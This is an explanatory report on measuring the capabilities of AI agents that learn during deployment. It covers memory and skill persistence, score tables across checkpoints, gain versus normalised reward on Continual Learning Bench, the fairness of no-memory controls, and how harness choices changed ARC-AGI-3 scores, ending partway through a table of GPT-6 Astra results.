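# Measuring the capability profiles of AI systems that learn during deployment

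## What changes when an AI system learns in use

Companies, governments and researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, to judge what an AI system can do. A tester runs the system through the tasks once and reports the percentage of successes. Many of the systems under test are now agents, which combine a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) with tools such as a web browser or a file system, and work through a job in many steps. Agents usually start every job from the same point, but a growing number carry something forward, such as notes about a user's preferences, a saved procedure for a recurring chore, or a model that the vendor has retrained on recent use. The abilities of these agents change as people use them, so a score from launch day can go out of date quickly.

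Systems that learn in use are *adaptive*, meaning that their later behaviour depends on what they experienced in earlier tasks. Their *state* is everything they carry from one task to the next. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) includes an agent that wakes once a day and consults yesterday's notes, but not one that runs round the clock and wipes its memory between requests. The notes must also influence the agent's later actions, which a log it never reads again cannot do.

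### What a static benchmark takes for granted

Ding and colleagues call the older pattern episodic, meaning that the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. Ordinary benchmarks fit this pattern closely. The tester assumes that the system does not change between the first question and the last. This assumption holds by construction for a model with fixed weights and an empty memory. It is also convenient, because another laboratory can repeat the test on the same system and expect roughly the same result.

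The tester also treats the tasks as independent. If nothing carries over from one task to another, their order doesn't matter, hundreds of them can run in parallel, and the average score is easy to interpret. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, point out that well-known agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench (repairing software) and WebArena (using websites), take the single task as their unit and follow a tradition of clearing memory between tasks. This procedure erases what a learning agent has learned before it can affect the next task, so an agent that would improve with every repair can get the same score as one that would repeat the same mistake for a year.

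Learning in use also affects how long a test result stays valid. Someone who reads a May result in June assumes that the system hasn't changed since May. An unchanged version number justifies that assumption as long as all learning happens in the vendor's laboratory. Once the system keeps notes, copies with the same version number start to differ on their first day of use, depending on what their users ask of them.

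### Capability profiles and unevenness

A single average score hides differences between tasks, even when the system isn't learning. Suppose a small firm tests an AI assistant on 100 letters, 100 invoices and 100 meeting requests. The assistant handles 90 of the letters and 70 of the invoices correctly, but only 40 of the meeting requests, because it confuses time zones. These three scores form its *capability profile*, and the large differences among them are its *unevenness*, also called jaggedness. An owner who relied on the average of 67% would greatly overestimate how well the assistant arranges meetings. Learning during use can then change each score by a different amount. For example, after a month of processing invoices, the assistant may handle them much better but still confuse time zones.

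### Places where learning accumulates

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into its weights and its harness. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set by training. The harness is the software around the model: prompts (its standing instructions), tools, memory files and the control code that connects them. Retraining the weights after every session costs too much, and training on a few recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities. Updating the harness costs little and takes effect at once, so it is the natural place for learning between sessions. Evaluators need to know exactly where a lesson is stored, because that determines how long it lasts and whose sessions it affects.

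The most temporary place for a system to keep what it learns is the working context, which is the text in front of the model at a given moment, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. Every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. A correction that a programmer types into the conversation therefore works only for that programmer and only until the session ends, unless something also saves it. The correction may be lost sooner if the context grows too long and software shortens it into a summary so that the model can continue, a step known as *compaction*. Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file from disk afterwards, but an instruction given only in conversation can disappear.

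Claude Code's notes last longer, until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The agent writes them itself, through a feature called auto memory, and sorts them into four kinds: facts about the user, corrections and approvals, ongoing project matters, and pointers to outside information. The notes apply to one repository (a project's store of code) on one machine, so two programmers who use the same model on the same project can have agents that have learned different things. By contrast, the instruction files that people write for a project are shared along with the code and reach the whole team. A saved note may also not affect what the agent does, because Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index at the start of a session, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them.

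ChatGPT retrieves memories from a larger store, picking items that look relevant to the request. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on plan and region. The memories apply to one account, and a project setting can restrict them further. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memories saved from it. Temporary chats create no memories but can still use old ones, so a tester who uses a temporary chat to exclude past memories has to choose the unpersonalized option before starting.

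Some of this store changes without any request from the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the company first offered a list of saved items in 2024, and in 2025 added a background process that draws memories from many chats. The 2026 version also updates memories over time, so that a trip the user "is going to" take becomes a trip the user took. The system's memories may therefore differ between two tests a month apart, even if the tester did nothing in between. Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", for a scheduled process that it offers to companies building their own agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says this process reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes, common workflows and shared team preferences, then updates the agents' memory. A lesson from one person's session can therefore change the agent that a colleague uses.

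Unlike a note, which usually holds a fact, a skill file holds a procedure. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, writes its own skill files. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent does so when it has worked out a workflow worth repeating, found a way around an error or received a correction, and it can patch or delete the file later. The agent has short descriptions of all skills from the start and loads a skill's full text only when needed. By default it saves changes without asking, sometimes in a background review after it has answered the user. The files stay on disk, normally within one user's profile. A team can point its agents at a shared folder, and if the agents have permission to write there, one agent's edit changes the procedure for the whole team.

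An agent's control code determines things that written notes cannot, such as where a message goes and the order in which checks run. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a research system that can rewrite the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people use through Slack, Discord and other channels, as well as its prompts, skills and memory. MOSS collects parts of real conversations in which the agent did badly, passes them to a separate coding agent for diagnosis and repair, and replays the same tasks on temporary copies of the repaired version. If the user consents, MOSS installs the new version, and it restores the old one if the new one fails a health check. Conversations, memories and credentials are stored separately and are kept when the version changes. The new code applies to everyone who uses that installation until it is replaced. It is also more reliable than a written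 instruction, which, as Cai and colleagues stress, helps only if the model reads it and complies. Anthropic likewise does not guarantee strict compliance with its instruction files.

Changes to the weights have the widest effect. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains its model Composer on the way users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from sessions with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights to earn more reward, runs tests to catch serious drops in performance, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so a score measured in the morning may describe a model that has been replaced by the evening. Each new version goes to everyone who uses Cursor's Auto setting, including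 people whose sessions were not used to train it, and stays in use until the next version arrives. Nobody can delete a single lesson from the weights the way they can delete a note.

Ding and colleagues count saved permissions, login credentials and unfinished commitments as part of a system's persistent state, along with memories in the ordinary sense. These can change a score without any learning. An agent that failed a task on its first day because it lacked a password may pass on its thirtieth if someone has since supplied one.

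### The score table

To follow a system through such changes, an evaluator needs scores from several moments as well as several skill areas. Chen and colleagues arrange them in a table with entries A[t,k], where t is the point in the system's experience and k is the skill area. For each entry the evaluator takes a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the system and its state, freezes it, and runs it on tasks that the system never meets while it adapts. If area k has n such tasks, then

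A[t,k] = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sᵢ is the copy's expected score on task i. Because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, Chen and colleagues estimate that expected score from eight attempts at each task. The frozen copy keeps nothing from the test, and the original system carries on with its work. Without this precaution the test would become one more lesson.

The table for the office assistant might look like this, with invented numbers. The firm first gives the assistant 50 invoice tasks and then 50 scheduling tasks.

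| Checkpoint | Letters | Invoices | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0, as delivered | 90 | 70 | 40 | 67 |
| t = 1, after the invoice tasks | 84 | 88 | 28 | 67 |
| t = 2, after the scheduling tasks | 84 | 80 | 61 | 75 |

A static benchmark reports only the row t = 0, but an adaptive profile needs the whole table. Each row is a capability profile at one moment, and each column is the history of one skill. Between t = 0 and t = 1, every score changes but the average stays at 67, because the assistant gains 18 points on invoices and loses a total of 18 across the other two areas. Chen and colleagues warn that one overall figure can come from balanced gains or from gains in one area offset by losses elsewhere. The invoice column also gives a reason to test along the way, since an evaluator who skipped t = 1 would see a rise from 70 to 80 and miss the fall from 88.

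The gap between the best and the worst score also changes, from 50 points to 60 and then to 23. Practice on familiar tasks can produce a drop like the last one while the general weakness remains. Scores can also rise for reasons other than the stored state, so evaluators add a no-memory control, in which the same system does the same tasks with its state reset before each one. Three checkpoints and three skill areas already require nine tests, and testing after every update would require too many, so Chen and colleagues choose a limited number of checkpoints.

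### Starting ability, improvement and scope

Suppose a firm tries out two systems on invoices. Both practise for a month on one client's paperwork. At the start and end of the month, the firm tests frozen copies of both on invoices neither system has seen, some from that client and some from a client new to both. The numbers are again invented.

| | Practised client, start | Practised client, end | New client, start | New client, end |
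|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 72 | 75 | 70 | 73 |
| System Y | 45 | 75 | 44 | 48 |

Both systems finish at 75 on the practised client's invoices, but System X improved by 3 points from 72, while System Y improved by 30 from 45. A report that gave only the final score would omit this difference. On the new client's invoices, X also gained 3 points but Y gained only 4, so most of what Y learned applies only to the practised client.

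The final score is the sum of a starting score and an improvement, so it cannot separate the two: 72 + 3 and 45 + 30 both equal 75. Adding the final score on the new client helps, but not enough, because a system that started with scores of 75 and 48 and never learned anything would have the same final scores as Y. Only the starting scores on both kinds of invoice rule that out. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to judging agents by their final performance: an agent may finish high because it started strong, and an improvement may not extend beyond the interactions that produced it. In their experiments with games such as chess, they therefore test saved copies of the agent from several points, against opponents of the difficulty met in practice and against stronger ones.

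The final score is a fair basis for choosing between X and Y if the firm will process only one client's invoices and they never change. If the client redesigns its forms, Y has at least shown that it can improve a lot with practice, which X has not yet done. For short jobs with new clients, X is much the better choice, at 73 against Y's 48, because the work would end before Y had time to practise.

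## Choosing task sequences and a no-memory control

System Y could improve on one client's invoices because those invoices have things in common. If the client always prints its tax number in the footer, an agent that notices this on the first invoice can use it on the next hundred. To measure learning, an evaluator has to choose tasks related in this way and show that any improvement comes from what the system retained from earlier tasks, not from easier tasks or luck.

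### Why a row of benchmark questions does not test learning

The easiest way to get a task sequence is to take an existing benchmark and let the system keep its memory from one question to the next. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, explains why this fails, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Solving a problem about triangles does not help with the next one about prime numbers. A system with an excellent memory would therefore score about the same as one with none, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it cannot learn. An evaluator could also mistake rising scores for learning when the later problems just happen to be easier. *AgentCL*, a June 2026 paper, similarly criticizes many recent tests of lifelong learning for putting tasks in sequence with little analysis of how they relate.

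Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set three conditions for a sequence that can reveal learning:

- **Room to improve.** The system must start well below the maximum score, and what it lacks must be specific to the task, so that more general training could not supply it. Otherwise a newer model would start near the top and look like a better learner.
- **Hidden structure shared between tasks.** The tasks must have something in common that the system can discover and reuse, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. Nobody tells the system what it is.
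- **Informative feedback.** Earlier tasks must produce evidence that helps with later ones, such as error messages, failed tests or correct answers.

The last condition is a matter of degree. In the benchmark's sales task, an agent forecasts demand for furniture and receives one score for 75 predictions. After a score of 0.945, one agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and cut its forecast to about 228 a year with no growth. The score fell slightly, to 0.936, so the agent then forecast growth of about 16% a year. The agent could not tell from a single score which of the 75 predictions was wrong, or whether it was too high or too low.

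Evaluators also need to give every system the same feedback, or some will have a better chance to learn than others. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) includes this requirement, but in its main setting an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. Weaker agents then see fewer tasks and gather less experience. The exam also lets evaluators start a block of tasks at any level, so they can compare agents on the same tasks.

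Asawa and colleagues argue that their conditions rule out chaining questions from existing benchmarks, but one of their own tasks comes close, using 19 software bugs from SWE-bench. It differs in how the bugs were selected. They come from only two projects, and within each project they are consecutive issues from a single year, with gaps of at most 120 days. Such bugs often involve the same files and test commands, so an agent that remembers these details can work faster. However, the code is public, so a model may have seen it in training.

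### Forty questions about one database

The benchmark's database task illustrates the conditions. The agent has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews, which covers office products, electronics and musical instruments. Before answering each question, it may run up to 15 exploratory queries in SQL, the standard language for databases.

The database is deliberately confusing. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, such as "vrf" for a verified purchase. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two groups, and one group lacks a table that the others have. A model cannot have learned any of this in training. Suppose question 8 is "How many verified purchases are there in electronics?" An agent that has already found the right table and column needs one query, while an agent starting afresh needs two or three more to find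 them.

The reward for a correct answer is

r = 1 − (exploratory queries used) / 15,

and a wrong or late answer earns 0. A correct answer after six queries therefore earns 0.6, and one after three queries earns 0.8. Getting the answer right matters far more than saving a few queries, which becomes important when interpreting the results.

After question 20 the researchers change the database, as a company does when it moves to a new system. This is an example of *concept drift*, a change in the environment that makes some earlier learning wrong. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that relies on its notes can query the old column without an error, and will receive a plausible but outdated price. The researchers also split a date into separate columns and rename a table. Much of what the agent knew remains true, so deleting all its notes would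 also be a mistake.

According to the paper, the agent has to detect the migration, but Asawa explained in a talk (Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026) that the agent is told about it. The task therefore tests whether an agent can work out which of its notes are out of date, and is weaker evidence of whether it would notice an unannounced change.

### Gain and normalised gain

Later questions may be easier, and a strong model may score highly from the start, so Asawa and colleagues run each system in two ways. In the stateful run, the system keeps everything it has accumulated. The stateless run is the no-memory control, with a reset before every question. The *gain* on question t is

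g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless),

where r_t is the reward on that question. A hard question lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The gain on the fifth question estimates how much the first four helped.

The average gain on the first question should be close to zero, because neither run has any earlier experience to use. If it is large over many runs, the two runs probably differ in something besides memory.

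Rewards in different tasks have different units, such as queries saved or money won at poker. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room that the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean).

Suppose an agent's average score is 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1. The agent gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

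The benchmark also reports *normalised reward*, which measures how well the system performed overall. It uses the same formula but replaces the system's own stateless mean in both places with a fixed reference, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without memory.

The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose the reference is 0.40. A weak system that improves from 0.10 to 0.28 with memory has a normalised gain of 20% but a normalised reward of −20%, because it still performs worse than the reference. A strong system that improves from 0.55 to 0.58 has a gain of 7% and a reward of 30%. The strong system is still the better choice for the job, even though it learned less. Asawa acknowledges that a system can score well on gain because it starts badly, and recommends comparing gain, reward and cost together.

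### The June 2026 study

The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of between 12 and 120 problems.

| Task | Problems | What the system can learn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including those silent at the moment | Overlap between reported and true channels |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Layout and test commands of two projects | Steps saved on solved bugs |
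| Cohort studies | 20 datasets | Factors behind survival from a fictional disease | Accuracy compared with a crude guess |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Meaning and format of tables and columns | Queries saved on correct answers |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Money won |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of price | Accuracy of forecasts |

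Two of the researchers reviewed each task, and two or three specialists in the field then judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether performance should measurably improve. The specialists spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review. Their approval is weaker evidence that a task can be learned than a demonstration of somebody learning it. In the cohort-study task, for example, specialists judged the hidden structure learnable, but no system extracted it. The agent receives no score between datasets in this task, so it has to learn by comparing the studies. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, is working on human scores for some tasks, which would help distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones.

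The study compares six ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest, full context, gives the model the whole history. With a notepad, the model keeps its own structured notes and sees them at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial coding agents that hold one long conversation and compact it when it grows. The researchers ran every system five times on each task, except Codex, which they generally ran once because of cost.

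The table gives the averages over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where the study has them. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| System and model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
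| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
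| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

Full context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on both measures, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats systems built to manage memory. The evidence for this is strongest in the comparison with ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full context with GPT-5.4 and gained less than half as much. The evidence is weak for Mem0, which had practically the same gain and cost as full context with GPT-5.4, although its reward was lower. The intervals of the leading systems also overlap. The researchers tested Mem0 and ACE only with GPT-5.4, so we can't tell from this study how either would have done with Sonnet.

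The notepad with Sonnet had a respectable gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%. We can see where the difference comes from by applying the two formulas to the study's totals for each task. The averages in the last row match the published ones.

| Task | Full context: gain (%) | Full context: reward (%) | Notepad: gain (%) | Notepad: reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 24 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
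| Software repair | 23 | 3 | 8 | −7 |
| Cohort studies | 7 | −10 | 16 | −79 |
| Database questions | 25 | 28 | 11 | 16 |
| Poker | 3 | 21 | −25 | −2 |
| Sales forecasting | 71 | 69 | 75 | 70 |
| Average | 25.4 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 3.5 |

Most of the gap between the notepad's two averages comes from the cohort studies. Without them, its average reward would be about 20%, and its average gain would hardly change. A score of zero on this task means the agent did no better than reporting the overall survival rate for every group of patients. Over the 20 datasets, the notepad system totalled −1.58 without its notes and −0.78 with them, so it did worse than that baseline even with notes. It had the largest gain of all twelve systems but still the lowest reward, because it scored so poorly without its notes.

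The notes hurt performance in poker, where the system won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) without them and only 115 with them. The sales task, by contrast, accounts for nearly half of the full-context system's average gain.

Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that sequences of tens of problems are shorter than many real deployments. The short length probably favours full context, since a history that fits in the model's context window after 40 questions may not fit after 4,000. They tested no system that learns by changing its weights, and no small or open-weight models. *ContinualSkillBench*, from August 2026, has longer sequences in some respects, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. There too, working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and domain. Its subtasks also get harder through the sequence,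 so an agent's raw scores could fall even while it was learning.

### Scores for newer models

The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, and its newest model was Claude Opus 4.7. Snorkel AI publishes results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other benchmarks, but not on this one. Some of the leaderboard's averages also differ from the paper's. Full context with Sonnet 4.6 has a gain of 24.1% and a reward of 19.6%, and Claude Code now also has a gain of 24.1%. The notepad with Sonnet still has a gain of 18.2%, but its reward is 13.2%, compared with 3.5% in the paper. Anyone who quotes a score from this benchmark should therefore say which version it comes from.

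Some evidence suggests that newer models do better. In the interview *Benchtalks #3* (Snorkel AI, 2026), Asawa said that Anthropic had used the benchmark to show its Fable model outperforming systems based on Opus and Sonnet, but gave no scores. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* summarises an article by Lance Martin about how three models handled their notes in the database task. Sonnet 4.6 mostly stored failures and guesses. Opus 4.7 flagged uncertain points but verified only 7% to 33% of them, while Fable 5 verified up to 73% (22 of 30) and turned what it found into general rules. Verifying and generalising notes could plausibly produce a higher gain, but these figures don't measure that gain.

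Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a different benchmark with nearly the same name. That benchmark has 1,899 separate tasks and tests whether a model can learn new material from a text it is given. Its scores are percentages of tasks solved, so they cannot fill the gaps in this leaderboard.

### Checking that the control is fair

Subtracting the control's score measures the gain accurately only if the reset clears every place where the agent keeps experience. In the sales task, for example, the agent's working folder normally carries over from one year to the next, along with any forecasting program it has written. Wiping the conversation but not the folder would leave much of the learning in place, raise the control's score and make the gain look too small. *SCLATE* (2026), which compares memory systems across ten models, reports that one model used a tool to recover rules from earlier sessions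 even when it had no memory system. This helps to explain why that model had the best no-memory score.

Gain can also reflect failures in the no-memory control rather than improvement in the system. In the database task, Sonnet with full context averaged a reward of 0.38 per question with memory and 0.16 without. The 0.16 would mean 12 or 13 queries per question if every answer had been correct, but the reward without memory often dropped to zero. With memory, it usually stayed above a certain level, so much of the gain came from avoiding failures. That is useful to a company with a database, but it is a different result from an agent that answers faster and faster.

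An average gain doesn't show whether a system kept learning or just learned one useful fact early. One fact learned on the first question, such as where to find the product names, might prevent failures on the other 39 questions and produce a large gain with no further learning. Evaluators can tell the two apart by plotting the runs with and without memory question by question, and by reporting the share of correct answers separately from the number of queries per correct answer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) similarly uses separate measures for how earlier experience affects where a machine-learning research agent starts, what it explores and how good its final result is.

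A control may fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A sample prompt from the cohort studies tells the agent to use its notes from earlier studies. If the control receives the same prompt, it may waste effort looking for notes that do not exist. Reading a few transcripts from the control would show whether this happens.

Normalising the gain creates another difficulty because the result depends heavily on the starting score. An improvement of 0.15 is a normalised gain of 25% for a system that starts at 0.40, but 75% for one that starts at 0.80. The result also depends on the maximum. In the database task the maximum is 1, which would require 40 correct answers without any exploratory queries. An agent that needs even one query per question cannot exceed 0.93, so a perfect learner would still fall short of 100%. In poker, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's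 strategy. A gain of 30% can mean different things in the two tasks, so evaluators should publish both raw averages and explain how they chose the maximum.

The order of the tasks affects the result even though each question serves as its own control. A question about electronics prices benefits from memory if an earlier question revealed that the prices are in cents, but not if it comes first. Asawa and colleagues therefore shuffle the problems between runs where the task allows it, but only within each stage, so that the database migration still comes after question 20. Evaluators who compare two systems should also give both the same set of orders, so that neither gets a more favorable set.

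A more serious weakness is that the study does not account for chance variation in the control. The researchers ran each system with memory five times but the control only once, reasoning that order makes no difference to a system that is reset every time. But a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, whatever the order. The error margins for gain include only the variation in the runs with memory, which is why the margins for gain and reward in each task are identical.

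Leaving out the control's variance could make the published standard errors much too small. Suppose a single control run varies as much as a single run with memory, and call the variance of either one σ². The average of five runs with memory has a variance of σ²/5. Subtracting one control run adds σ², for a total of 6σ²/5, so the correct standard error is √6, or about 2.4, times the published one. In the database task, Claude Code's total gain of 13.9 would still be clear if its standard error rose from 1.2 to 2.9. Its gain in poker, 58.5 with a standard error of 29.4, would not be clear after the same correction, and neither would the gap of 7.2 percentage points between full context and the notepad with Sonnet. The control may vary less than this, since its order never matters, but we can't tell from the study. Running the control five times as well would show how much it varies.

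Memory may also change how much work an agent does. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests agents on small visual puzzles that return later with new inputs, so an agent can benefit from remembering a method but not an answer. Foma (2026), in *Told what to keep, they keep it*, notes that one of the agents used its coding tool an average of 2.7 times per puzzle with memory on and 15.4 times with memory off. Subtracting the memory-off score from the memory-on score therefore mixes the value of the memories with the effect of doing less work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, recommends judging memory at a fixed amount of computing and comparing the system with a copy that has the same memories but can no longer update them. If the updating system does no better than this copy, the later updates did not help.

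*Continual-ARC* also includes a stricter control for the effect of advice. Without instructions on what to store, the agents stored nothing that helped when a puzzle returned. They began to benefit when the researchers told them what to keep. But the instructions alone might have helped them solve puzzles, so the researchers gave the same instructions to a control and wiped its memory. Compared with this control, agents using GPT-6 Luna saved between 17% and 62% of the costs that remembering could have avoided. An agent using Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had no measurable savings with the same instructions.

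## Setting the memory, software and effort the system is allowed

The agents in *Continual-ARC* stored nothing useful until the researchers told them what to keep. An evaluator who tested GPT-6 Luna without those instructions would have concluded that it couldn't learn from earlier puzzles. A finding about learning therefore applies to a model together with its harness, its memory rules and the amount of practice it had. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a system's best performance, and a test that doesn't bring out that performance *under-elicits* the system. Learning is easy to under-elicit because a detail the system loses on the first task is unavailable in every later one.

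### Settings that can change the result

Before the first task, the evaluator has to decide what the system keeps between steps and between tasks. This can include its private reasoning, a record of its actions, and its own notes. The evaluator also sets the compaction threshold, the length of text at which compaction begins. A low threshold gives the system more chances to lose a detail, but a high one can make the model less accurate because it has to work with a very long text.

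Tools affect the result too. An agent that can run code can write a program to store a game's rules and plan its moves. Some harnesses also let an agent start subagents, which are additional copies of a model that do part of the work and report back. With four subagents, an agent can try four strategies at once instead of one at a time.

A system's score depends on how many attempts it gets and which of them count. The best of five scores is usually higher than their average, even for a system that learns nothing. Knowing how it will be scored can also change how a system behaves. If only the last two attempts count, a system that knows this can experiment in the earlier ones without lowering its score, while one that doesn't know may avoid risks throughout.

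### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and acts as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has discovered. The player therefore has to learn from one level to the next.

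The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. It counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. According to *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, a completed level earns

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the upper-median number among first-time human players who completed the level. An unfinished level earns 0. If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. The technical report prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.

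Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose one agent takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on the first two levels and then matches it on the other three. Its score is (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 = 85%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels and takes twice as many actions on the other three scores only 40%. The measure rewards agents that play well once they have had time to learn the game.

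The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a solution that slow would earn at most 4% for that level. But the agent also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth more, so the limit could lower a slow starter's score by more than that 4%.

The average person scores well below 100%. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public, but the baseline for each level includes only the testers who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

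Scores from different months may also reflect different rules. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) explains that on April 14, 2026, the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median, raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, and republished fifteen games. An evaluator should also state which set of games the agent played. There are 25 public games and 55 "semi-private" ones, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. The technical report describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder.

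### Why the foundation avoided elaborate harnesses

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. The foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and argued that a truly general system wouldn't need outside help tailored to the task. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, excluding that of the people who had built software around it.

The foundation supported this policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that results from engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The evidence is more mixed, because the game with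 the 97.1% score was not one of the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness helped on at least one new game. Nobody could have known in advance that it would.

OpenAI raised a different objection in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. Its engineers found that the foundation's harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters.

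OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in its own products, so it had a commercial interest in this result, but the change is large. Neither feature contains any information about the games, so the foundation's concern about handcrafted strategies doesn't apply here. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two features, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

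Other harnesses change much more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way, with the same weights that had earned 13.3%. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98%. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting for Sol and Fable 5 for the combination. They kept the better result, so both scores reflect second attempts as well as the harness.

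### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning between requests and used compaction. The foundation ran both tests at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

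| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
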